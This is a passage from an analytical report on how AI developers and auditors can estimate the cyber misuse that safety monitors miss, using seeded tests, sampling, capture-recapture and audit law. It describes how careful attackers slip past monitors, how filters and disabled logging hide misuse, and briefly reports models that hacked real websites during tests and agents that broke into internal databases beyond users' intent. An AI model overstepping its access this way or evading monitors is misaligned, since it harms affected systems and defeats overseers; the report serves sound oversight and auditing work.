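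The company could narrow the explanations by publishing how many cyber requests its classifiers blocked or rerouted on Fable, how many accounts sent them and how many of those accounts its investigators reviewed. Many confirmed attempts would show that attackers had reached Fable and that the classifiers had stopped at least some of their requests. A very low count would be harder to interpret, because attackers might have stayed away or disguised their requests well enough to get past the classifiers.

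## Estimating what the monitor missed

A developer can count only the misuse it caught and has to estimate the rest. Counts of banned accounts and similar figures don't help much with that estimate. A developer can get a better one by planting known misuse and counting how much the monitor catches, by reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions, or by comparing the cases that two separate channels found.

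### Why the usual figures don't reveal missed misuse

Suppose 10,000 accounts misuse a model over six months, and the developer catches 10% of them and reports 1,000 bans. For the next six months it reports 2,000. The table gives three possible reasons for the increase.

| What changed | Misusing accounts | Share caught | Correct bans | Wrongful bans | Misusing accounts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
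| Starting point | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Misuse doubled | 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 0 | 18,000 |
| Recall doubled | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| The developer began banning innocent users | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

The developer would publish the same number of bans whether the number of missed accounts had doubled or fallen. Bans could also double without any new attackers if banned users kept opening new accounts.

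Real figures are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, compared with 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The table adds Anthropic's figures for the second halves of 2024 and 2025.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
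| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Misuse may have grown, Anthropic may have caught more of it, or the company may have started enforcing its terms of service or regional rules much more strictly. Adding those rules to the grounds for a ban can't explain the rise, because Anthropic had already done so in the earlier period. The share of appeals that succeeded also tripled, perhaps because Anthropic made more mistakes, its reviewers became more lenient or different people appealed. None of these figures is specific to cyber misuse.

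Anthropic's child-safety figures show more directly how a new detector can raise a count. In early 2025 the company described only a system that matched images against known abuse material. A year later, 2,018 of its 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child-abuse material came from a classifier that looks for previously unknown material. Image matching alone would have missed that material, so those reports don't show that users' behaviour changed.

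Other common measures have similar problems:

| Change in the reported figure | A reassuring explanation | A worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked requests halve | Attackers gave up | Attackers learned to disguise their requests |
| Reviewed flags double | More reviewers cleared a backlog | The monitor raised twice as many false alarms |
| Precision doubles | The monitor got better at recognising legitimate work | A higher threshold left only the most obvious attacks |
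| Time from flag to ban halves | Investigators worked faster | Investigators closed the easy cases and left the hard ones open |

A flag count can even be zero because logging was switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that switched off both Anthropic's biological classifiers and the logging of flags on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people used these platforms over eleven months, and no flags were recorded, regardless of how many dangerous requests they made.

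Precision can improve while a monitor gets worse at catching misuse. Anthropic filters the flags from its monitoring of AI agents inside the company before people review them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this filter cut false positives about 185-fold, but in two cases it also removed most of the true positives. Suppose a monitor raises 100 true flags and 18,500 false ones, and a filter leaves 40 true and 100 false. Precision rises from 0.5% to 29%, but reviewers never see 60 of the 100 true flags.

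An average precision can also hide large differences between kinds of misuse. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used a list of words to flag users' abusive messages to chatbots, then had Claude Opus 4.8 check a sample. The flags were right 82.4% of the time for jailbreak attempts and 1.3% for hate. The researchers corrected their totals by multiplying the number of flags by the precision, which removes the false alarms but doesn't add the abuse that contained none of the listed words.

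Better detection can make response times look worse. Suppose a developer catches 90 campaigns, each two days after it began. It then improves its monitor and also catches 30 campaigns that had been running for 60 days. The average time from first misuse to ban rises from 2 days to 16.5, although the developer now stops more campaigns. The average also excludes campaigns that the developer never finds.

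### Estimating recall from seeded tests

In a seeded test, the developer knows how much misuse there is because its own testers produced it. If testers run 50 simulated campaigns and the monitoring system catches 45, estimated recall is 45 ÷ 50, or 90%.

With only 50 campaigns, chance could have raised or lowered the result by several percentage points. A *95% confidence interval* shows by how much. If the developer repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for small samples and for results near 0% or 100%. Its limits are:

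(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of campaigns caught (0.9), *n* is the number of campaigns (50) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 79% to 96%. If the monitor had caught 450 of 500 campaigns, the interval would narrow to between 87% and 92%.

The developer can use the estimate of recall to work out how much real misuse it missed:

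misuse missed = real cases caught × (1 − recall) ÷ recall

If the monitor caught 180 real campaigns in the same period and its recall was 90%, it missed 20. At the ends of the interval for recall, the number missed would be 8 or 49. A fairly narrow range for recall can therefore mean a sixfold range in the number of missed campaigns, so a developer should report both ranges.

#### When the seeds differ from real attacks

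The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that the simulated campaigns were easier to catch than real ones. A seeded test has the same weakness as a benchmark. Pramod and colleagues expect benchmark results to overestimate safety because real attackers can always try something the benchmark's designers didn't think of.

The developer can correct for a difference it knows about. Suppose 40 of the 50 campaigns were quick attacks, of which the monitor caught 39, and ten were slow ones spread over several weeks, of which it caught six. Recall is 97.5% for quick attacks and 60% for slow ones. The overall figure depends on the mix:

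overall recall = (share of quick attacks × 97.5%) + (share of slow attacks × 60%)

Recall is 90% for the test's mix of attacks. It would be 79% if half of real campaigns were slow, and 64% if nine in ten were. The developer doesn't know the real mix, because the cases it has caught underrepresent whatever its monitor tends to miss. It can still publish recall for each kind of attack so readers can calculate overall recall for different mixes. But the test included only ten slow campaigns, so the interval for recall on them runs from 31% to 83%.

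The formula also assumes that the 50 results are independent. If testers made ten small variations on each of five attacks, the monitor would probably catch or miss most variations of an attack together. The test would then provide little more information than five campaigns, and the interval would be much too narrow.

Known past incidents can also serve as seeds. Anthropic had found three incidents in which its models, given internet access by mistake during tests, hacked real websites. It then found a fourth, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its first review had missed. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again.

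That result is reassuring but weak as an estimate of recall. With four catches out of four, the Wilson interval runs from 51% to 100%. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than an incident of a kind it had never seen.

### Reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions

A developer can look for missed misuse by having reviewers read sessions that the monitor didn't flag. Unlike a seeded test, this covers what real users did. But missed misuse is so rare that reviewers may read thousands of sessions without finding any.

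Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no misuse. The true rate may still be above zero. If a fraction *r* of unflagged sessions is misuse, then:

chance of finding none in *n* sessions = (1 − *r*)^*n*

At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of reviewers finding no cases is about 5%. At any higher rate, they would have found at least one case more than 95% of the time. The developer can therefore treat 0.1% as a 95% upper limit on the rate. A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer, with an upper limit of about 3 ÷ *n* when reviewers find nothing in *n* sessions.

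For a service with 10 million sessions a day, 0.1% is 10,000 sessions. At ten minutes per session, the review would have taken 500 hours, and it couldn't rule out that the monitor missed that many sessions every day.

A much larger sample would lower the limit, but reviewing it soon becomes impractical. In the earlier example of a service with 100 misuse sessions a day, a monitor with 90% recall missed ten of them. To show by random review that no more than ten unflagged sessions in 10 million were misuse, reviewers would have to spend 500,000 hours reading about three million sessions and find no misuse.

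These calculations also assume that reviewers recognise every case they read. If they recognised only 70%, the upper limit from 3,000 clean sessions would rise from 0.1% to about 0.14%. Reviewers who read single sessions might recognise almost no attacks that are split across many sessions, so the developer should also sample accounts and have reviewers read each account's history.

#### Sampling the right traffic

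A random sample describes only the traffic from which the developer drew it. *You Get What You Sample* (2026) measured how the source of a sample affects estimates of security problems on websites. Random samples from Tranco, a ranking of popular sites, gave consistent results, but the share of sites with problems was about 30% lower than in samples from Common Crawl, a much broader collection of web pages. Larger samples didn't close the gap.

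A developer that sampled only the sessions it retains could make the same kind of error, and reading more of them wouldn't correct it.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) estimates how often OpenAI's GPT-5 models misbehaved, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers included only users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out the API, the coding tool Codex, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. They say their estimates best represent this selection of traffic. A similar sample would be a poor basis for estimating cyber misuse, because attackers often use coding tools and the API, and someone planning a crime may be less likely to share their data.

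#### Reading more of the risky sessions

Reviewers find more misuse if they concentrate on sessions where it is more likely. The developer divides unflagged traffic into groups, called *strata*, and reads a larger share of the risky ones. It then scales up each group's result separately:

missed sessions in a group = sessions in the group × (misuse found ÷ sessions reviewed)

Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million unflagged sessions scored just below the monitor's threshold. They include 900 missed attacks, and the rest of the traffic includes another 100. A simple random sample of 3,000 would find none of these 1,000 attacks about 74% of the time. If reviewers instead took 2,000 sessions from the risky group and 1,000 from the rest, a typical result would be:

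| Group | Sessions | Reviewed | Misuse found | Estimated missed sessions | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 2,000 | 18 | 900 | 570 to 1,420 |
| All other unflagged sessions | 9,900,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | Up to about 30,000 |

The developer now has a useful estimate for the risky group and 18 real examples it can use to improve its monitor. But it has learned less about the rest of the traffic than it would have from a simple sample, since it can't rule out 30,000 missed sessions there. Concentrating on risky sessions gives a better estimate of the total only if the developer has other good reasons to believe that the remaining traffic contains little misuse. An attack disguised as a story, for example, might score so low that it falls outside the risky group.

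The separate scaling also matters, because dividing the 18 cases by all 3,000 sessions would give 0.6%, or 60,000 missed sessions in the whole service.

*From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), which tests ways of finding expressions of grievance in text, uses different samples for different measurements. It uses sentences that score high on a word list to measure how often the list is right, and sentences that score very low to find what the list misses. Estimating how common grievance is requires a random sample of all sentences, or a mixture weighted to represent them. The low-scoring sample leaves out sentences with middling scores, so a developer that copied this design would also need to review sessions just below its monitor's threshold, where many missed attacks may be.

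#### Using a model as the reviewer

*MCPHunt* (2026) comes close to the kind of review a developer would need, though on test data and at a much smaller scale. It tests whether AI agents leak sensitive data when they use several tools. Its detector looks for exact copies of planted secrets, so it can miss a secret that the agent shortens or paraphrases. To estimate how often this happened, the researchers drew a random sample of 150 from the 698 records in which an agent had read sensitive data but the detector had found no leak. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 read everything the agent had sent out in each one.

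Claude found signs of a leak in 12 of the 150 records, or 8%, with a Wilson interval of 4.6% to 13.5%. At that rate, the detector would have missed about 56 leaks across all 698 records, and plausibly between 32 and 94. This estimate relies on one model's judgement.

A model can review far more sessions than people can, so it could make a sample of three million feasible. Its own errors would then become the main problem. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions, people would have to check about 3,000 false alarms to find perhaps three real attacks. It might also miss the same disguised attacks as the original monitor, especially if the same developer built both.

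After Anthropic discovered the gap in its biological classifiers, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had written in the 133 million affected exchanges. The Next Web reports that Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

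This second search of all the traffic was thorough, but staff read only the transcripts that Claude had flagged and 30 randomly chosen ones from the red-teaming, so their reading tested Claude's precision but not its recall. To estimate what Claude had missed, they would also have needed to read a random sample of the transcripts it passed as harmless.

A developer may also run an expensive monitor on a random fraction of its traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of the company's report, says that Anthropic monitors 0.2% of one type of internal traffic this way. At that rate, each case found represents about 500 in the full traffic. Sampling works well for common problems but badly for rare ones. If five single-session attacks occurred in that traffic, the sample would have only about a 1% chance of including any of them. The blogger notes that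 all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating for misaligned models happened in this traffic.

### Comparing two channels

*Capture-recapture* estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete counts. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations. For example, they mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases are missing from disease registries, which is the subject of *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022).

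For misuse monitoring, one channel could be the automated monitors and the other could be leads from outside, such as tips from victims and other companies. Suppose the monitors found 60 real cases, outside leads pointed to 40, and 12 cases were on both lists. The monitors therefore caught 12 of the 40 cases that outsiders knew about, or 30%. If they caught the same share of all cases, their 60 finds are 30% of the total, which must be 200. As a formula:

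estimated total = (cases found by monitors × cases found by outside leads) ÷ cases found by both

The two channels together found 88 different cases (60 + 40 − 12), so the developer missed 112.

The estimate is uncertain because the overlap is small. The Wilson interval for 12 out of 40 runs from 18% to 45%. If we treat the 60 cases as fixed, that range implies a total of roughly 130 to 330 cases, of which about 45 to 245 were missed.

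To use the method, a developer has to record which channels found each case. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists the data needed when two inspectors check the same products: the number of defects found only by the first inspector, only by the second, and by both. In the example, these numbers are 48, 28 and 12. The developer also has to recognise when both channels found the same attacker. If it failed to match four of the 12 shared cases because the attackers had used different accounts, the overlap would fall to eight and the estimated total would rise to 300.

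#### When the channels influence each other

The formula assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that a case on the first list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. This is unlikely to be true of attackers, because a careless criminal who uses obvious prompts may also leave traces on a victim's network, while a careful one avoids both. The table shows what happens if there are really 500 attackers of these two kinds.

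| | Careless attackers | Careful attackers | All attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Found by monitors | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Found by outside leads | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Found by both (average) | 11.2 | 0.6 | 11.8 |

The developer would see almost the same counts as before and again estimate a total of about 200. That estimate implies it missed about 112 attackers, when it actually missed about 412. The careless attackers account for nearly all of the overlap, which makes the monitors appear to catch a larger share of all attackers than they do.

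Estimating the number of each kind of attacker separately would correct this in principle. But the developer would usually find at most one careful attacker who appears on both lists. The formula divides by zero if there are none, and if there is one it gives an estimate of 240 careful attackers, well below the real 400.

The developer's own procedures can also link the channels. If it tells a partner about an attacker and the partner sends back a report, the case may wrongly appear as an independent outside lead. Twelve such cases would raise outside leads to 52 and the overlap to 24, cutting the estimated total to 130. The estimate can also be too high if the monitors stop some attacks so early that no victim notices them. If this removed six of the 12 shared cases from the outside list, the list would shrink to 34 and the overlap to six. The estimate would rise to 340 because the attacks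 stopped early would look like cases that outsiders had missed.

An auditor can't tell from two lists whether the channels are independent. More channels help, provided they don't all make the same mistakes. *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2018) estimated how accurate antivirus products were without knowing which files were really malicious. The estimated share of malicious files was 57% with 47 products and 64% with only four popular ones. Using only those four also lowered Kaspersky's estimated false-positive rate from 19% to 6%. The researchers treated the results from all 47 products as the truth, which is an assumption. An AI developer is unlikely to have nearly that many independent ways to find misuse.

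Adding more channels cannot account for attackers whom none of the channels could find. An attacker has almost no chance of appearing on any list if they use an account without data retention, send only harmless-looking requests and attack victims who don't notice. A capture-recapture estimate is therefore often best read as a rough minimum, unless the developer has reason to think the channels overlap less than they would by chance.

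#### When the methods disagree

In the invented examples, estimated recall was 90% in the seeded test and 30% by capture-recapture. One developer could get both results without making a mistake. The seeded attacks may have been easier to catch than real ones, or testers may have run them only on traffic that the monitor reads, while outside leads also exposed attacks in traffic it doesn't read. Victims and other companies may also report mainly the attacks that monitors find hardest to recognise.

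To test these explanations, the developer can check which of the 28 cases found only through outside leads passed through a monitor, then have testers imitate them in a new seeded test. If the monitor catches most of the imitations, the original failures probably had another cause, such as a gap in coverage. If it misses most of them, the 90% figure was too high for attacks of this kind.

### What developers have published

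No AI developer appears to have published an estimate of the cyber misuse that its monitoring missed. According to the blogger's review, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has no chapter on offensive cyber misuse and gives it no risk rating, because the company's policy doesn't require the report to assess that threat.

Anthropic has some of the information it would need for a capture-recapture estimate. But Guru and colleagues don't say how many of their 832 accounts came from automated safeguards, how many from investigators and how many from both. Even with those numbers, the estimate would be unreliable if investigators had often started from automated flags. The total would also leave out banned accounts that lacked enough detail for the study.

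Reports from outside the company may be a more independent source of evidence. Anthropic pays other firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs that people have broken its safeguards. If Anthropic recorded whether its monitors had already flagged each attacker these firms found, it could estimate recall on real attackers that the monitors didn't select. These attackers would probably be people who discuss or sell their methods, so the estimate would be weak evidence of recall on state-sponsored groups that keep their methods secret.

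## What an auditor should ask for and how to weigh it

An outside auditor with a developer's records could attempt the estimates that developers haven't published. As of December 2026, though, hardly anyone has the legal power to demand those records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessments of AI companies at the end of 2025 and found that only a few developers took part, all voluntarily.

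### Who may audit, and from when

The EU has the strongest existing powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, demand documents and test models itself. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Brundage and colleagues find that the code fully covers intentional misuse, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover it only partly.

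SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It doesn't require an outside audit, and neither does the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois is the first state to require audits of AI developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

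| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | The Commission can demand documents and test models |
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | Outside evaluation in some cases |
| California SB 53 | In force | No audit required |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No audit required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Yearly audit from 1 January 2028 |
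| California SB 813 | Signed; criteria for approving auditors due by 1 January 2028 | Voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | Signed; register of auditors due by 1 January 2029 | Only registered auditors may do certain audits from that date |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | Companies agree to use an outside auditor |

The two newer California laws regulate auditors, not developers. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the law doesn't require any developer to hire an approved auditor or undergo an audit, although *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows the law's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. According to CalMatters' *AB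 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it.

Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so an auditor can't use it to compel a company to grant access.

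### What the Illinois law leaves out

In the Senate's version of the Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including that it follow its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. This test is narrower than an examination of "model risks and mitigations", which is how Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits. If a developer promises only "ongoing monitoring for misuse" in its framework, it could comply with a monitor that misses most attacks. An auditor should therefore give separate verdicts on whether the developer kept its promises and whether its monitoring works.

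The law's incident reports won't reveal much cyber misuse either. Developers will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Harm from a cyberattack qualifies only if the attack kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the GTG-1002 campaign, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so a similar campaign might not count even if it caused billions of dollars in damage.

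Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois's law closely follows the definitions in the California and New York laws, so those laws probably have the same gap. The EU's broader definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, whether or not people directed the attack.

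Illinois requires a developer reporting an incident to give the date, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to say when a monitor first flagged the activity or when anyone read the flag, so an auditor needs the developer's own records to find out.

### The evidence to request

Seven kinds of record provide most of what an auditor needs. They should all cover the same period and use the same names for products, models and accounts. Otherwise, the auditor may mistakenly apply a test result from one product to the traffic of another.

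| Evidence | Claim it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage inventory and exceptions | The monitor reads most of the traffic | It may omit internal tools, contractors' platforms or versions made for one customer |
| Detector specifications | The monitor looks for the right behaviour | The running system may differ from the design |
| Raw test results | The monitor catches known kinds of misuse | The developer may leave out bad rounds or difficult examples |
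| Log of threshold changes | The test results still apply | Other changes can alter what a score means |
| Sample of unflagged sessions | Few attacks get past the monitor | Reviewers may fail to recognise an attack |
| Full case register | Investigators deal with the misuse they learn about | It may omit tips and cases closed without action |
| Review backlog | People read flags in time | The backlog also shrinks when flags expire unread |

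#### Coverage inventory

Billing records are a good check on the inventory because a different department keeps them for a different purpose. If customers paid for 100 trillion tokens in a month and the routes in the inventory carried 94 trillion, 6% of paid traffic went through routes that nobody listed.

An auditor won't find unpaid use in billing records, such as contractors' use of the platforms on which Anthropic had switched off its biological classifiers, but might find it in records of how the company uses its computing hardware. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine these hardware records partly because a developer that can't account for its computing may not know everything its models are doing.

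They also warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an audit is right about the main product but misses a riskier version elsewhere, such as a model adapted for one customer or a copy running in a customer's own data centre. The auditor can send a harmless, marked request through every listed route and look for it in the monitor's records. Each exception should have a start date, an end date and the name of the person who approved it.

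#### Detectors and test results

A detector's specification should state which behaviour it targets, which text it reads, its version, its threshold and what happens when a score crosses that threshold. The auditor can check that the specification describes the system in use by running the same examples through both the developer's test copy and the production service. If the scores differ, the test results may come from a different detector than the one in production.

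The auditor needs raw results that give the label, score and date of every example, along with a list of every round of testing. Suppose a monitor with a true recall of 70% goes through 20 rounds of 50 attacks each. Chance alone would typically give the best round a recall of about 82%. A developer that published only this round would overstate the monitor's recall by about 12 percentage points, even though the published result was real.

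The auditor should then rerun a random sample of the tests and add new examples that the developer hasn't seen. Even the least demanding kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose lets the auditor switch safety classifiers on and off. Running the same attacks both ways shows how much the classifiers add to the model's own refusals.

#### Threshold changes

Raw scores also let the auditor calculate the effect of a later threshold change. Suppose that in March, 70 of 100 test attacks scored above the threshold of 0.7, and 55 of those scored above 0.8. If the developer raised the threshold to 0.8 in May to reduce false alarms, recall on the test set fell to 55%, although the published figure may still be 70%.

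A detector can start flagging fewer requests even when a complete threshold log shows no change. Retraining the detector may lower its scores while the threshold stays the same, and the developer may send some users' requests to a different classifier. Brundage and colleagues call this problem "configuration drift". The developer can detect it by running a fixed set of examples through production every week. If the scores jump in a week with no logged change, someone has changed something without recording it.

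#### Unflagged sessions

The auditor should choose the sample of unflagged sessions and account histories, because the developer could leave out accounts that might embarrass it. They should also hide some known attacks in the sample to see how many the reviewers recognise.

#### Cases and backlog

To check the case register for omissions, the auditor can compare it with other records, such as tips from victims, messages from other companies and customers' reports of stolen keys. If 60 randomly chosen tips all appear in the register, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it omits no more than 5% of such tips. Even a complete register would contain only misuse that somebody noticed. The auditor should also trace registered cases back to the original flags and bans to check the dates.

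A review backlog can be small because flags are deleted before anyone reads them. Suppose the monitor raised 10,000 flags in a quarter. Reviewers read 6,000, the system deleted 3,500 unread after 30 days, and 500 are still waiting. The developer could report a backlog of only 500, even though 35% of the flags were never read and no longer exist. To interpret the backlog, the auditor should ask for all four numbers, broken down by severity and age.

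### When the auditor may not read the content

The Senate's version of the Illinois bill gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read the documents on its premises. An auditor can work within these limits when reviewing specifications, logs and test results, but a developer may have promised its customers that no outsider will read their conversations.

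If the developer's staff may read the account records but the auditor may not, the auditor can choose accounts at random and have two staff members review each one separately. The auditor can also hide test accounts with known misuse among them. The auditor would see only the reviewers' verdicts, but could check those on the test accounts against the known answers. Disagreements between the reviewers would also show how often the evidence was unclear. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share. Someone with permission to read the originals would have to check a random sample of the summaries against them.

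Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, even Anthropic's staff may not read the stored conversations, but an auditor can still become a customer. The auditor could open an account for an invented company, write all of its conversations, and compare each one with the resulting alerts.

One recent attack would make a good model for such a test. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's September report describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The auditor could run a harmless imitation over several sessions against prepared machines and check whether an alert file appears. They would need to repeat the test on Amazon's and Google's platforms, because those companies run the monitoring there.

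Tests of this kind measure recall on the auditor's own examples but don't show how much misuse there is among real customers. Alert counts help a little, but Anthropic's alerts also cover AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, for instance by breaking into an internal database. The auditor would need a separate count of deliberate misuse.

Some customers might agree to review a random sample of their own traffic with the auditor present. A company using the model for attacks is unlikely to volunteer, so the auditor should record the amount of misuse in this traffic as unknown.

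### Three approaches to judging safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute, Clymer and colleagues, and Brundage and colleagues each propose a way to judge this kind of evidence. All three want outsiders to test the safeguards or check the evidence, and the assessment to continue after release.

That agreement is partly due to shared authorship. Several people who wrote the safety case with Clymer work at the AI Security Institute, and they followed its guidance. The Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as part of the same line of work.

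The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a process in which a developer states what its safeguards have to achieve and against which attackers, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work and plans regular reassessments. The developer then writes a justification, which outsiders can criticise. Developers therefore commit to a claim before they see the evidence. But the Institute's example requirement is that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. No monitor can prevent every such attack, so an auditor should ask how many attacks, and of what severity, the developer would accept.

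Clymer and colleagues ask for a numerical limit on expected harm. They acknowledge that their method works less well for threats such as hacking, where there are too many routes to harm for any list of test requests to cover. They suggest testing malware tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless programming. If testers can't get help even with those, they probably can't get help with harder ones.

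Speed is a more serious obstacle to using their method for cyberattacks. In their example simulation, three months pass between the discovery of a universal jailbreak and risk exceeding the limit, so a developer that responds within one month is in time. An AI-assisted intrusion can take hours. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem, so an auditor shouldn't accept a plan to respond to cyber misuse within a month based on their example.

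Brundage and colleagues are more concerned with how far the auditor can trust the developer's records. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- *AAL-1* takes from a few weeks to a few months. The auditor tests one system and relies heavily on what the company provides.
- *AAL-2* takes months and adds internal documents, samples of logs, information about past incidents and interviews with staff in several departments.
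- *AAL-3* lasts for years, with full access to the models and authority to examine any area of concern.
- *AAL-4* involves continuous checks designed to detect active deception.

Examining the case register and the decisions behind threshold changes requires at least an AAL-2 audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year and considered the two higher levels not yet feasible. Audits at the lower two levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to find fraud. If a developer deleted embarrassing cases before handing over its register, auditors working at AAL-2 might not notice.

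Results the auditor produced deserve the most weight, followed by records the auditor selected at random. Examples the developer chose deserve the least, even when they are all accurate.

### Combining coverage, recall and review

Suppose the auditor has checked the records and accepts three figures. The developer's cross-request monitor covers 80% of traffic, as in the earlier inventory example. Its recall on that traffic is 70%, and reviewers correctly confirm 90% of the true flags. The share of misuse that the developer detects is then:

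0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.504, or about 50%

Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one applies to the misuse that reaches its stage. Coverage is measured over all traffic, so using it here assumes that misuse is spread evenly across that traffic. Recall is measured in tests, so using it assumes that real attacks are as easy to catch as the test attacks. Using the review figure assumes that reviewers do as well on these attacks as they do on average. If all three assumptions hold, the answer is 50%. The table shows the results when they don't.

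| Situation | Misuse in covered traffic | Recall | Confirmed by reviewers | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors independent | 80% | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Vetting keeps attackers out of uncovered traffic | 95% | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Attackers prefer uncovered traffic | 50% | 70% | 90% | 32% |
| Attackers also disguise their work well | 50% | 40% | 60% | 12% |
| Reviewers read only 60% of flags | 80% | 70% | 54% | 30% |

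The fourth row is the most worrying because an attacker's care lowers all three figures. A careful attacker chooses an account without data retention, writes requests that look harmless and has a convincing explanation if a reviewer looks. The developer's averages could all be correct while it detects only 12% of such attackers.

Sampling error widens the range further. If the 70% recall came from catching 35 of 50 simulated campaigns, its 95% interval runs from 56% to 81%. With the other two figures fixed, the detection rate could then range from about 40% to 58%.

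The calculation also leaves out any misuse that request-level monitors catch in the uncovered 20%. If they flagged 30% of the misuse there, and reviewers confirmed 90% of those flags, total detection would rise from 50% to about 56%.

### From detection to residual risk

A detection rate of 50% might be excellent for petty fraud and unacceptable for attacks on power grids. To estimate residual risk, the auditor also needs to know how many attempts there are, how much harm each would do and how much of it happens before the developer acts:

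residual harm = attempts × harm per attempt × (1 − detection rate × share of harm prevented)

A hypothetical developer's model attracts 200 serious misuse attempts a year. Without intervention, each would cause an average of $400,000 in damage, counting failed attempts as zero, for a total of $80 million. The developer detects half of the attempts and prevents 60% of the damage from each of those, because the rest has already happened. This reduces the total damage by only 30%, to about $56 million.

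The detection rate is about 50% in every row of the next table.

| Situation | Residual harm per year |
|---|---|
| Starting point | $56 million |
| Attempts double | $112 million |
| Earlier action prevents 90% of the damage from detected attempts | $44 million |
| Ten careful attackers account for three-quarters of the potential damage, and the developer detects 12% of them | $69 million |

#### The number of attempts

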